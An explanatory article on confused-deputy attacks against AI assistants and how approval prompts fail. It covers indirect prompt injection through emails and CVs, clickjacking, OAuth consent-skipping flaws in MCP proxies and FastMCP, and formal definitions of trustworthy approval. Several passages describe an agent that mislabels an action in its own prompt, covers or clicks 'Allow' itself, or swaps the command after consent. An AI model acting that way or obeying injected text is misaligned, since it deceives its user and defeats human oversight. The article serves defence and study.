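# Confused-deputy attacks and misleading approval prompts in AI assistants

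## Assistants that act with borrowed authority, and why they ask for approval

In a confused-deputy attack, someone with little authority gets a program to misuse the greater authority it holds on someone else's behalf. AI assistants are a recent target for this old kind of attack. An assistant that can send mail, run commands or spend money does so through its user's accounts, so an outsider who can steer it can use those accounts too. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, a dialog in which the user allows or refuses an action before it happens.

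### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper that tells "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. Users could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, so that it could keep statistics there on which language features people used. The billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and told the compiler to send the debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler's licence was valid, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

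Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could block output to other directories, but people had good reasons to want it there. It could block output to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and a user with proper access might want a file there. It could block output to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to amend the compiler for every new sensitive file. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and it had no way to mark which of the two a given write relied on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

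The licence is a case of ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone considered worthy. A program names a file, and the system grants or refuses the request according to who is asking. Most everyday computing works like this. It goes wrong when one party supplies the permission and another chooses what to use it on. Miller and colleagues stress that the compiler had the authority to write to the billing file but used it for the wrong purpose.

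Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over, so knowing the file's name would not help. Capabilities make confusion easier to avoid but do not rule it out, because a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still use the wrong one. Researchers have begun to build capability systems for language models.

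### An assistant reads an email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a stranger, and the email contains a sentence asking the assistant to send back a tax file from the user's drive. The assistant writes the summary and also emails the file to the stranger. The mail service receives a valid request made with the user's credentials and delivers the email. The assistant used the user's authority for both actions, but the user wanted only the summary. The mail service's records would not show that sending the file was the stranger's idea.

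Two mechanisms make this possible. The first is the tool call. A language model by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model without tools as suggesting steps that the user carries out by hand. With tools, the model can write a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool. The example contains at least two such calls, one to fetch the email and one to send the file.

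The other is prompt injection, which is text in material the assistant reads that the model treats as an instruction. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will process it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV that a recruiter's software will score. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it because a database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls language models an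 "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there may never be a complete fix.

If David C is right, the assistant is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, and its programmers lacked only a way to tell the operating system which was which. In an assistant, the user's request and the stranger's sentence arrive in one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Labelling each authority correctly doesn't help if the assistant doesn't know whose request it is carrying out. David C concludes that ordinary software around the model has to limit what it can do, and that designers should assume the worst an attacker could manage with direct access to the same tools.

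He relays a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The assistant would lose the power to send files when it opened the stranger's email, so the theft would fail. But the rule would also block ordinary errands. Suppose the email comes from the user's accountant, who needs the tax file, and the user has told the assistant to read the message and send her whatever she asks for. The tool calls are the same as in the theft, and the email may look much the same. Hardy had the same problem with SYSX, where any rule strict enough to protect the billing file also blocked people with a legitimate request. The errand differs from the theft because the user wants the file sent, and the simplest way for the assistant to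 find that out is to ask.

### What the user agrees to, and when

An approval prompt pauses a tool call after the model has written it and before the tool runs. If the user allows the call, it runs with the user's credentials. If not, the software drops it. Whether a prompt appears depends on the product and on two standards that many products share.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard to replace the custom connection that each new data source used to need. The application the user deals with is the client, and the tools come from servers, which are often small programs on the user's own machine. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. The standard prescribes no particular way of involving the user, but it recommends "a human in the loop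 with the ability to deny tool invocations". The 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), says that applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts for operations. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST a requirement, so a client that never asks can still conform. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, urged developers to treat each SHOULD as a MUST.

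OAuth is the standard by which a user lets one service act on their account at another without sharing a password. It applies earlier, typically when the user connects an assistant to a mailbox and agrees to a list of permissions. At that point the user can decide whether the assistant may use the mailbox, but not whether it should send a particular message, because nobody has written the message yet. MCP's November 2025 revision added a way to ask for permissions step by step rather than all at the start, according to the change list in Model Context Protocol (2025). *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, points out that using the OAuth layer is optional.

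A standing rule, such as "always allow", is a permission that the user gives in advance for a class of actions. It falls between a one-off grant and a prompt for every action. Standing rules spare people many prompts, but they have the same weakness as the compiler's licence, which Tymshare granted for one statistics file and which covered everything else in the directory. A user who clicks "always allow" on outgoing mail while arranging a dinner has also allowed the email with the tax file. Some rule is unavoidable when nobody is at the keyboard. Under the Model Context Protocol project's draft extension for file transfers, the application gets the user's approval before it sends a file, or follows a policy if no user is present.

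### Forged requests and stolen clicks on the web

Web browsers had both of these problems, borrowed authority and unreliable clicks, well before assistants did. When someone logs in to a site, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies them, and attaches it to later requests to that site, no matter which page triggered them. This is another example of ambient authority. In Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, the browser takes the compiler's role because it works for both the user and every site the user visits, and nothing in a request shows which of them initiated it.

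Cross-site request forgery exploits borrowed authority. A malicious page makes a logged-in browser send a request that the user did not choose, and the receiving site acts on it. OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a page from a volunteer web security organisation, defines the attack as forcing users to carry out unwanted actions on a site where they are logged in. The common defence is for the site to put an unguessable secret in its own forms and reject requests that lack it. Y-Security's *CWE-352* reproduces further advice from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which is to send the user a separate confirmation request for especially dangerous operations. The approval prompt in an AI assistant has the same purpose.

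A confirmation prompt protects users only if they intend the click that answers it. Interface redressing means altering, covering or timing what is on a screen so that a click does something other than what it appears to do. Clickjacking is the best-known form, though *On the fragility and limitations of current Browser-provided Clickjacking protection schemes* (Lekies, Heiderich and colleagues, 2012) uses the two terms interchangeably. In the classic version, the user sees a simple game. A transparent page from a site where the user is logged in covers the game, with a real button exactly above the spot where the user will click. When the user clicks on the game, the browser delivers the click to the invisible button, and the webcam starts recording. OWASP reports that an attack of this kind on the settings page of Adobe's Flash plugin could give any Flash animation access to a computer's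 camera and microphone, and that another spread a worm across Twitter.

Request-forgery defences don't stop clickjacking. The attacker's page cannot press the button itself, but once the user presses it, those defences no longer help, according to lecture slides in University of Calgary's *Clickjacking (UI Redressing)*. The request then comes from the genuine page and includes the secret. The attack also works without transparency. Waterken describes a page that keeps the user clicking and switches to the dangerous button an instant before the next click. Kaminsky (2015), in *Defcon 23*, describes a $1,000 payment box with a picture of "$1.00" over the price. The user presses the intended button but agrees to the wrong sum, and the payment service cannot check what was on the screen.

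The two camps that studied clickjacking disagree about its cause. Waterken attributes it to ambient authority and would give every page with a dangerous button an unguessable address, so that an attacker could never load it. *Clickjacking*, by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, says the root cause is that the attacker presents a sensitive control out of context. The second explanation looks more useful for assistants, because an attacker who steers an assistant doesn't need a secret address to make an approval prompt appear. The assistant only has to attempt the action. If it can also operate the screen, it may be able to cover the prompt or click it.

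### Four ways for consent to be missing

An action can go ahead without the user's genuine consent in four ways. The stolen tax file can illustrate all of them.

1. The software asked no question. The client had no prompt for sending mail, or a standing rule already covered it. Cross-site request forgery is the counterpart on the web.
2. The question misdescribed the action. The prompt mentioned a reply to the stranger and left out the attachment. This can happen without any false statement: Willison shows a client that hid its horizontal scrollbar, so that the private part of an outgoing message lay out of view beyond the edge of the box.
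3. The click landed on something else. The user meant to dismiss a notice or play a game, and the click went to "Allow".
4. The question was accurate, but the user did not read or understand it. The prompt named the file and the recipient, and the user, on the thirtieth prompt of the morning, approved it. Home firewalls had this trouble years ago. People often couldn't tell whether a program had a good reason to go online, and they risked falling into the habit of clicking "OK".

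These categories overlap somewhat. Kaminsky's false price uses a screen trick to misdescribe the action, and a prompt full of raw code can be accurate but incomprehensible to most people. The categories are still useful because the problems need different fixes. Clearer wording doesn't help someone whose click landed in the wrong place, and people may not read a prompt even if no attacker can alter it.

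Several kinds of evidence bear on these failures, each with different limits. Formal analysis can establish what an approval would have to guarantee, given its assumptions, but not whether any product provides that guarantee. A case report proves that a failure can happen but is nearly useless for judging how often. Software audits can find cases where the action displayed differs from the action that runs, even if no attacker has exploited the difference yet. Experiments on agents measure failure rates only for the tasks and models tested. Experiments with people give the most direct evidence of whether anyone reads the prompt, though participants with nothing at stake may behave differently at home. Usage records cover many real decisions, including how often people click "Allow", but don't show whether they understood the question. Tests of prototype defences show what is achievable, though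 usually only against attacks the designers had in mind.

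## What an approval would have to guarantee: the formal definitions

The theft of the tax file could get past an approval prompt in several ways, but listing them doesn't define a sound approval. A definition has to state how three things relate: what the user sees, what the user's answer commits to, and what the software then does. Designers of digital signatures and online payments worked on this problem well before AI assistants existed, and three papers from 2026 address it for agents.

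### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is calculated from a secret key and the bits of a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. But the signer reads words on a screen, not the bits themselves. Engineers call the requirement that the words match the bits "what you see is what you sign."

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong", because a signer only ever sees one of the possible representations of the bits. In their model, one component displays the document and another signs it. A good design can make sure that both receive the same bits, but the display component still has to turn those bits into letters and pictures. They write F_S for the steps that do this on the signer's side and F_V for the steps on the side of whoever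 checks the signature. Their requirement is

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ stands for "means the same as". It has to hold for every later check, on any computer. The two displays don't have to look alike. An order sent by fax comes out blurrier than the original, and it is still the same order if the recipient can tell that it is complete and unambiguous. An assistant's approval differs in that a program, not a second reader, acts on the result. The user's reading of the prompt then has to mean the same as what the program does, which is harder to check than whether two people would read a page the same way.

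Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, point out that a strong signature algorithm is no help if someone has tampered with the computer that runs it. The signature could then make a person liable for a document they never saw, or let them escape liability for one they did see. They consider signing on ordinary computers untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to tell whether such a machine is intact. Their method gets certainty about the display by restricting what people can sign, and it works directly only for plain text in ASCII, a basic set of letters, digits and punctuation marks.

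The other classical remedy is a trusted path, which takes control of the display away from untrusted software. *Trusted path*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a mechanism through which a user communicates directly with a system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can activate it, and it "cannot be imitated by untrusted software". The last requirement matters because a convincing fake prompt can do as much damage as a tampered real one.

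### A code that works for one payment

Suppose a tenant pays €900 in rent online and the bank asks for a code to confirm the payment. If the code proved only that the tenant was present, it would work just as well for a transfer to a thief. European law deals with this through dynamic linking, which ties the code to one amount and one payee.

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process, so a correct code does not comply if the screen was falsified. Other articles require that the provider accept each code only once and that nobody be able to forge one. Breaking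 one element of the authentication, such as the password, must not compromise another, such as the phone. The recitals, which EU Monitor reproduces, explain that remote payments need these extra rules because they carry a higher risk of fraud. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, adds that the regulation prescribes no particular technology and that the payer's own device need not compute the code.

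Two facts, the amount and the payee, are enough for most payments, but many other actions need more. The harmful part of an email could be its recipients, text, attachments or a blind copy. Even for payments, two facts can be too few. When a payer approves a batch, the regulation ties the code to the total amount and the specified payees, so as worded it does not require the code to fix how much each payee receives.

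The regulation also allows something like standing rules. A provider may skip the strong check for payees on the payer's trusted list, for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for remote payments of up to €30. These permissions have limits that an "always allow" button may lack. Creating or changing the trusted list requires the strong check. The exemption for small payments ends under one of two tests, either when payments since the last strong check total more than €100 or when there have been more than five in a row.

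### Consent Integrity, condition by condition

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) applies these ideas to a coding agent that writes its own approval prompts. If compromised, such an agent can describe one action and carry out another. Weng calls the missing property Consent Integrity. It relies on a mediator, a trusted program that intercepts each of the agent's actions before it reaches the machine. Let A be the real action and R(A) the representation of it that the user sees. A system has Consent Integrity if four conditions hold for every consequential action A.

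Suppose a user wants to free some disk space and is willing to delete a folder of old drafts, but text in a web page has steered the assistant towards deleting the user's photos instead.

**Truthful rendering** means that the mediator computes R(A) from A, never from the agent's description. Without it, the prompt contains whatever the agent writes. For example, the agent could propose to delete the photos but label the action "Delete old drafts", and the user might agree. The user can't distinguish this label from an accurate one written by an honest agent.

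**Faithfulness** means that R(A) shows the facts that matter for security, even if someone has disguised the command. Weng lists these facts: data leaving over the network and where it goes, running code fetched from the network, reading passwords or other credentials, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the agreed work folder. If only this condition fails, the trusted mediator still writes the prompt from the real action, but describes it only as running a script called "cleanup". This description is true but omits that the script permanently deletes the photos.

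**Trusted path** means that the agent cannot draw anything in the channel that shows R(A), cover it, or answer for the user. Without it, even if the prompt correctly warns that the photos will be permanently deleted, the agent could cover the warning with another window or press "Allow" itself. This is the clickjacking problem, with the assistant in place of the malicious web page.

**Binding to execution** means that no action A′ ≠ A can run under the consent the user gave to R(A). If only this condition fails, the user sees an accurate prompt about the old drafts and approves it with a genuine click, but the agent changes the folder name before the command runs, so the action the user approved never takes place.

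All four conditions presuppose that the agent cannot bypass the mediator. If it can delete files by a route the mediator doesn't monitor, the user sees no prompt, and the quality of the prompts is irrelevant. Weng calls this requirement total mediation and assumes it holds. The definition also applies only to "consequential" actions, so someone has to decide in advance which actions count.

### Why agents are harder than hardware wallets

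Weng compares the mediator with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency and has its own screen. Even if the computer it plugs into is infected with malware, the wallet still shows the recipient and amount, because those details travel from a protected chip to the wallet's screen without passing through the computer's software.

The comparison with a wallet fails for two reasons. A wallet's trusted chip describes the transaction, but an agent's approval prompt usually comes from the agent itself, which an attacker may have taken over. The agent also has no trustworthy part that could describe the action instead, so an outside program has to do it by watching what the agent does.

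The second difficulty is that an agent's action reaches the mediator as a low-level event, such as a program launch, a network request or a file write. A cryptocurrency transaction is easier to interpret because it is a fixed string of bytes that a little decoding turns into a recipient and an amount. An agent's command may be encoded, or it may start a script that starts something else. In Weng's worked example, the agent describes the action as "Apply the recommended editor settings", while the command downloads code from the internet and runs it. The mediator has to determine this from the command while an adversary tries to prevent it.

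The mediator cannot always succeed. Weng's standard example is an opaque compiled program, which the mediator may be unable to read at all. Full faithfulness is therefore an ideal, and Weng sets a more modest target for real systems, which is to avoid silent approval bypasses. A silent approval bypass happens when a security-relevant action runs after approval and the mediator has neither shown the relevant fact nor flagged the action as high-risk or impossible to inspect.

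The weaker guarantee is relative to an analyzer D, the software that interprets actions for the mediator. It keeps the conditions on truthful rendering, trusted path and binding, but replaces full faithfulness with a requirement that the system show every security-relevant fact D can soundly extract and flag whatever D cannot classify. In the photo example, a prompt that reads "run cleanup" with no warning leads to a silent bypass, but one that reads "run a program that could not be inspected" does not, even if the user clicks "Allow" and loses the photos.

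An analyzer that understood nothing could therefore satisfy the guarantee by flagging every action, which would make the product nearly useless. The guarantee's value also depends on how often the warning appears during ordinary work. An analyzer may also mistake a harmful command for a harmless one and fail to flag it. Weng traces the harmful commands that still go unflagged in a prototype to a list of trusted tools that may run without a prompt. Shortening the list produces more warnings, and lengthening it lets more harmful commands through. Weng thinks a mediator that only examines actions at this boundary can adjust this trade-off but not avoid it.

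### Out of the agent's reach, and good for one action

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) draws on two-factor login and dynamic linking to derive a two-part test for approvals. A second login factor helps because an attacker who has the first still cannot get the second. If someone types both a password and a one-time code into the same fake login page, whoever runs that page gets both, so the two protect no better than a single factor against that attacker. Under the paper's test, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who has compromised the agent still cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

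Familiar kinds of approval fail one part or the other. "Reply yes to continue" fails the first, since the agent writes the question and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it. Approving a whole session with a tap on a phone meets the first part but not the second. Moving the prompt to the phone doesn't help much if the agent still writes the text, because the user is approving the agent's description rather than the action itself.

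To make the first part precise, Kodathala and colleagues define the agent's reach as everything it controls: its memory, its tools, every surface it reads or writes (including the chat with the user), the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. They then assume that an attacker controls all of this and that the user is honest. The approval is an independent factor if, under these conditions, there is only a negligible probability that any action runs without the user having approved either the action or a grant that covers it. "Negligible" has its usual meaning in cryptography, too small for any realistic attacker to exploit.

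For the second part, trusted software rewrites each tool call in a standard form, Δ, and computes a digest h(Δ) from it. A digest is a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same one. The user's device signs a message that commits to the digest. If the approval carries the digest h₀ and some action Δ′ runs under it, then the definition requires

h(Δ′) = h₀

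so a call with even one changed argument has no valid approval. The standard form is there so that the same call always gives the same fingerprint, however the agent happens to write it.

Kodathala and colleagues break the test down into seven properties:

- **Agent independence:** nothing within the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, cover or replay the approval.
- **Effect binding:** only the action whose digest the user's device signed can run.
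- **Freshness and single use:** an approval expires and allows one execution at most.
- **Trusted rendering:** trusted code computes the whole prompt from the action, apart from one labelled box for the agent's own explanation, and two different actions never produce the same prompt.
- **Non-repudiation:** an outsider who has the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed this action.
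- **Scope integrity:** a standing grant covers only calls that match every argument the user approved, except those it explicitly leaves open within a limit.
- **Flood resistance:** an agent cannot get its way by sending large numbers of requests.

A factor's independence depends on where it is, not what kind it is. A passkey, a cryptographic key that people use to log in without a password, is a strong second factor for a human, but it adds nothing if it is stored on the agent's own computer, where the agent can reach it. This rule is stricter than Weng's, which allows a trusted prompt on the same machine if the agent cannot touch it. He considers that path weakest in a terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate channel. The stricter rule protects against attackers who take over the whole machine, but it requires the user to pick up a phone.

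The single-use property stops an approved action A from running twice. Weng's wording of the binding condition forbids a different action A′ from running, but it doesn't clearly forbid a repeat of A. Sending the rent again would cost the tenant another €900, although deleting the old drafts again would change nothing. Each approval therefore carries a one-off number and an expiry time, and the system marks it as used in one indivisible step, so two requests arriving at the same moment cannot both succeed.

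Flood resistance concerns the user more than the prompt. Each request in a flood may be accurate, securely displayed and valid for only one action, yet the user may still approve the fifteenth just to stop the requests. Attackers already exploit this by sending repeated login notifications to people's phones. The remedies are to limit how fast requests can arrive and how many can wait at once, merge duplicates, and lock out a requester after repeated refusals. These measures give the agent fewer chances but don't make the user more careful with each one. An agent can also avoid prompts by splitting a large payment into pieces that are each too small to trigger one. The remedy is a limit on the total, like the €100 limit in the European rules.

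Kodathala and colleagues checked a reference design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. The proof that only approved actions run needs three assumptions. First, the user decides from the trusted part of the prompt, not the agent's explanation. Second, only the owner can register the owner's first approval device. Third, the page that shows the prompt sends the matching action to the device for signing. The user has to trust the page to do this because the device does not display what it signs.

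Tamarin found an attack each time Kodathala and colleagues dropped one of these assumptions. Without the first, the agent can write "send 5 to alice" next to an action that pays 500 to the attacker, and the user believes the explanation and taps. The signature is valid and covers the payment of 500, so an outsider who checked it later would correctly conclude that the user's device had approved that payment. They therefore claim only that the record proves what the key signed. Proving that the user saw the action requires a further assumption about the page that displayed it. Josang and Alfayyadh had the same worry about digital signatures.

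### Permission for actions that don't exist yet

Weng's definition compares an approved action with the action that runs. A standing rule doesn't fit this picture well. When a user clicks "always allow", there may be no particular command yet, so there is nothing to compare the later command with. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, handles this by separating the grant G, which is the permission, from the later call c:

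G = (principal, agent, session, tool, scope)

c = (agent, session, tool, arguments)

The principal is the person who gave the permission, and the scope is the pattern the permission covers, such as one exact command or all commands that begin a certain way. G contains the agent and session present when the principal gave the permission, while c contains the agent and session that issue the call.

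Wang needs four more pieces of notation. D_G(c) is true if the call falls within the grant. σ is the state of the computer when the call runs, including any scripts that start automatically. E(c, σ) is the set of things that actually happen as a result. Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that the grant's own text permits. "Approval laundering" occurs when the software runs c without asking again and

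¬D_G(c) or E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c).

In words, either the call falls outside the grant, or it has at least one effect that the grant never permitted.

In one example of the first kind, a user allows the main assistant to run a script, and the assistant starts a helper agent that runs it under the same permission. In another, the user gives permission in one session, and the assistant uses it in a different session days later.

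For the second kind, Wang gives an example from git, a program that developers use to keep a history of their files. A developer approves one exact command, which saves a set of changes to the history. The project also has a hook, a script that git runs automatically, which adds every changed file before each save. The approval doesn't mention this hook. When the assistant later issues exactly the approved command, the developer's private scratch notes go into the history with the other changes. There is no attacker, and the model does nothing it isn't allowed to do.

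Software can detect the first kind by comparing recorded fields, such as the identity of the agent. It can't detect the second kind that way, because all the fields match, as would a digest of the approved command. So the meaning of "exactly the action that runs" depends on what counts as part of the action. Kodathala and colleagues build the standard form from the tool call, so it would leave out a hook that the call doesn't mention. Weng's mediator is supposed to intercept program launches and file writes, so a complete version might catch the hook as a separate event. It would then have to decide whether the hook needs its own prompt, and prompting for every such event could mean many prompts, because developers' computers run many small scripts.

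Both of Wang's conditions rest on a policy that Wang wrote, under which permission does not carry over to other agents or later sessions unless the user has set that up. Wang calls this a research stipulation and accepts that a user could have meant to authorise later sessions in advance. Someone who clicks "always" may well mean to include them. Wang also gives no general formula for Perm_G(c), and instead lists in a table the effect that the grant does not permit in each test scenario. For instance, a program that runs software tests may read the usual test files, but not the one file that the experimenter put out of bounds. This works for a controlled experiment but gives little help in deciding a new case. When Wang reports that an assistant exceeded its grant, this means that the assistant departed from the stated policy. It does not show that a particular user was surprised.

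Neither of Wang's conditions depends on the wording of the prompt. Whether Render(G), the text the user saw when giving permission, fairly represents the grant is a separate question. A call can therefore stay within its grant and have only permitted effects even if the user never understood what they were granting.

### Accurate prompts and deceived users

None of these definitions requires the user to understand what they approve. Weng acknowledges that the mechanism, like a hardware wallet, guarantees a faithful presentation but not comprehension. Kodathala and colleagues likewise exclude cases where a person knowingly approves a harmful action that the prompt displays truthfully. These limits are reasonable for an engineering definition, since software can compare two digests but cannot check what a user was thinking. However, a system could satisfy every condition while its users approve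 everything unread.

Checking one action at a time also misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes actions that are acceptable by themselves but complete a series of steps the user had ruled out. Suppose a manager has told an assistant never to send salary figures outside the company. The assistant asks to copy some figures into a report, and an hour later it asks to email the report to a client. Both prompts may be accurate, and the manager may have good reasons to approve each one, but together the two actions would send salary figures to the client.

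The hardest case is a user who understands the prompt but approves it because of a false belief about the world. Suppose the tenant's assistant summarises a fake email claiming that the landlord has a new bank account. The assistant prepares the rent payment, and trusted software shows the correct amount and the account that will actually receive it. The tenant approves, and exactly that payment goes out, once. The tenant knew the amount and destination, so in one sense they consented, but they agreed only because they thought the account was the landlord's. The definitions count the approval as valid, and it's hard to see how they could do otherwise, because the false belief came from the email and not from the prompt.

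European payment law treats this as a separate problem from dynamic linking. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), a new Payment Services Regulation would give a right to a refund to consumers whom a fraudster manipulated into paying by posing as their payment provider. They would have to report the fraud promptly to the provider and the police, and they would lose the right if the provider could prove fraud or gross negligence on their part. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the right does not extend to investment scams, romance scams or fake police officers. The tenant would not qualify either, because the email came from a fake landlord rather than a fake bank. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled a vote on the package for 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

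## Case reports of actions the user never agreed to

The deceived tenant at least saw the payment before approving it. In the cases below, software acted for people who were never asked about the action, or who had answered a question about something else. Security researchers found most of these failures by attacking their own accounts and test systems. Their reports usually record how the vendor responded, but they are a poor guide to how often such failures occur, because researchers publish the attacks that work and thieves keep quiet about their own. One case, a tampered software release in February 2026, reached people who were not involved in any research.

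### How a sign-in can skip the consent page

Suppose a user wants an assistant to read files on an online drive. The assistant's application often can't access the drive directly, so it sends its requests to an MCP server, which passes them on to the drive. Developers call such a server a proxy.

Proxies are common because applications have trouble registering with sign-in services, according to Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*. OAuth requires an application to register with a service before it can ask users for access, and developers can't register in advance with every service their users might want. MCP addressed this with dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself on the spot, but most existing sign-in services don't accept it. Obsidian Security tested 660 and found only 27 that did. A proxy gets round the problem by letting any application register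 with it, while using one fixed identity at the drive's sign-in service. Every request therefore reaches that service under the same identity, whichever application began it.

When the user agrees to a connection, the application receives an authorization code, a short-lived string that it exchanges for an access token. The token gives access to the user's account. The code goes to the return address that the application gave when it registered, so whoever controls that address gets access.

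Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* sets out how the code can end up with an attacker:

1. The user connects their own assistant through the proxy and agrees on the drive's consent page. The drive's sign-in service leaves a cookie in the browser to record that this user has agreed to the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a new application with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
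3. The attacker sends the user a link that begins a sign-in for the new application.
4. The user clicks the link. The sign-in service finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's identity and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends its code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the drive as the user.

The user sees a link and whatever page loads after it. Nobody has stolen a password, and the sign-in service is honouring consent the user gave earlier. The user agreed to let one application use the drive through the proxy, but the service's cookie records only that the user agreed to the proxy. In Wang's notation, the grant has lost the field that names the agent, so it covers any application that comes through the same proxy.

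The attack depends on four conditions: the proxy uses one fixed identity, it lets applications register themselves, the sign-in service remembers consent, and the proxy doesn't ask for consent for each application. The proxy's operator may have little influence over the sign-in service and may need open registration, so the guidance focuses on making the proxy ask for consent for each application.

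### What the guidance requires

The proxy must keep a list of the applications each user has approved and check it before sending the user on to the drive. If the user hasn't approved the application, the proxy shows its own consent page. This page must name the application, list the permissions it wants and show the return address. It must also protect against forged requests and stop other sites from loading it inside a frame, to guard against clickjacking. The return address in each sign-in request must match the registered one exactly. A looser rule, such as pattern matching, could let through an address that belongs to someone else.

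The return address is probably the most useful item on the consent page. An application supplies its own name, so an attacker can pick a familiar one, but the code has to arrive at an address the attacker controls. The current Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires sign-in services to display the address's hostname, which identifies the site. This helps less when the application runs on the user's own computer, because many such programs use the same local address. For these programs, the specification only recommends an extra warning. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some services omit the address altogether. The study also describes services that accept an application's claimed identity without checking that anyone registered it, which can put a trusted name on an attacker's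 consent page.

A consent page can describe an application accurately and still be approved by the wrong person. In a variant that Obsidian Security discovered, the attacker opens the proxy's consent page, clicks "Allow" for their own application, and then sends the victim a link to the second half of the sign-in. The link takes the victim's browser straight to the drive's sign-in service, which has the earlier consent on record and doesn't show another prompt.

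The remedy is to tie the approval to the browser where it happened. After the click, the proxy stores a random value in that browser and refuses to finish any sign-in that comes back without the matching value. Under the guidance, each value works once and expires quickly, for example after ten minutes. The proxy also must not set the value before the user approves, since that would let an attacker skip the approval page. Obsidian Security found that an attacker who has already taken over a neighbouring web address can get past this defence too, by planting a cookie from there. The guidance now requires a type of cookie that browsers tie to one exact site.

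These repairs resemble the single-use and expiry rules in Kodathala and colleagues' design. Kodathala and colleagues assume that the owner registered the first approval device, but a proxy has no record of who owns a browser that connects for the first time.

### Square, FastMCP and a survey of servers

Obsidian Security found these flaws in working products. Square, a payments company, ran an MCP server that let assistants look up a merchant's data and process transactions. The server had a consent page, but an attacker could approve the request in the victim's place. In a demonstration, a merchant who had previously connected the server clicked one link, and the researchers could then call Square's services as that merchant. The exposed data included transaction history and bank account details.

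Square responded by restricting the return addresses that new applications could register. Applications registered before the change kept their old addresses, so the attack still worked through them. Another company, which Obsidian Security doesn't name, had set its sign-in service to trust the proxy and never ask for consent, so an attacker there didn't need to register an application. Obsidian Security reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. The MCP specification gained explicit guidance on these risks that November.

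A company that builds an MCP server often relies on a library for the sign-in code, and then one missing check can affect every product that uses the library. FastMCP, a popular framework for MCP servers, had three such lapses in about seven months:

- In October 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) recorded that an attacker could take over accounts through FastMCP's proxy. Miggo's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* traces this to a function that didn't verify consent for the specific application making the request. Version 2.13.0 fixed it.
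- In March 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) recorded that the proxy didn't properly check the user's consent when a sign-in came back from GitHub. GitHub skips its own consent page for applications the user has already authorised, so neither side was certain to ask. Version 3.2.0 fixed it.
- In May 2026, Aikido (2026) reported that in some configurations the consent screen silently reused a remembered approval, even when another website had started the request. Version 3.3.0 uses information from the browser about where the request came from, and asks again if it came from another site or if the information is missing.

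The May flaw affected versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4, the first of which was the release that fixed the March flaw. Each advisory concerns a different point in the same sign-in, and the code has to handle all of them correctly. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025) describes a Cloudflare sign-in library that failed to check the return address against those the application was allowed to use. The November 2025 specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) requires an exact check.

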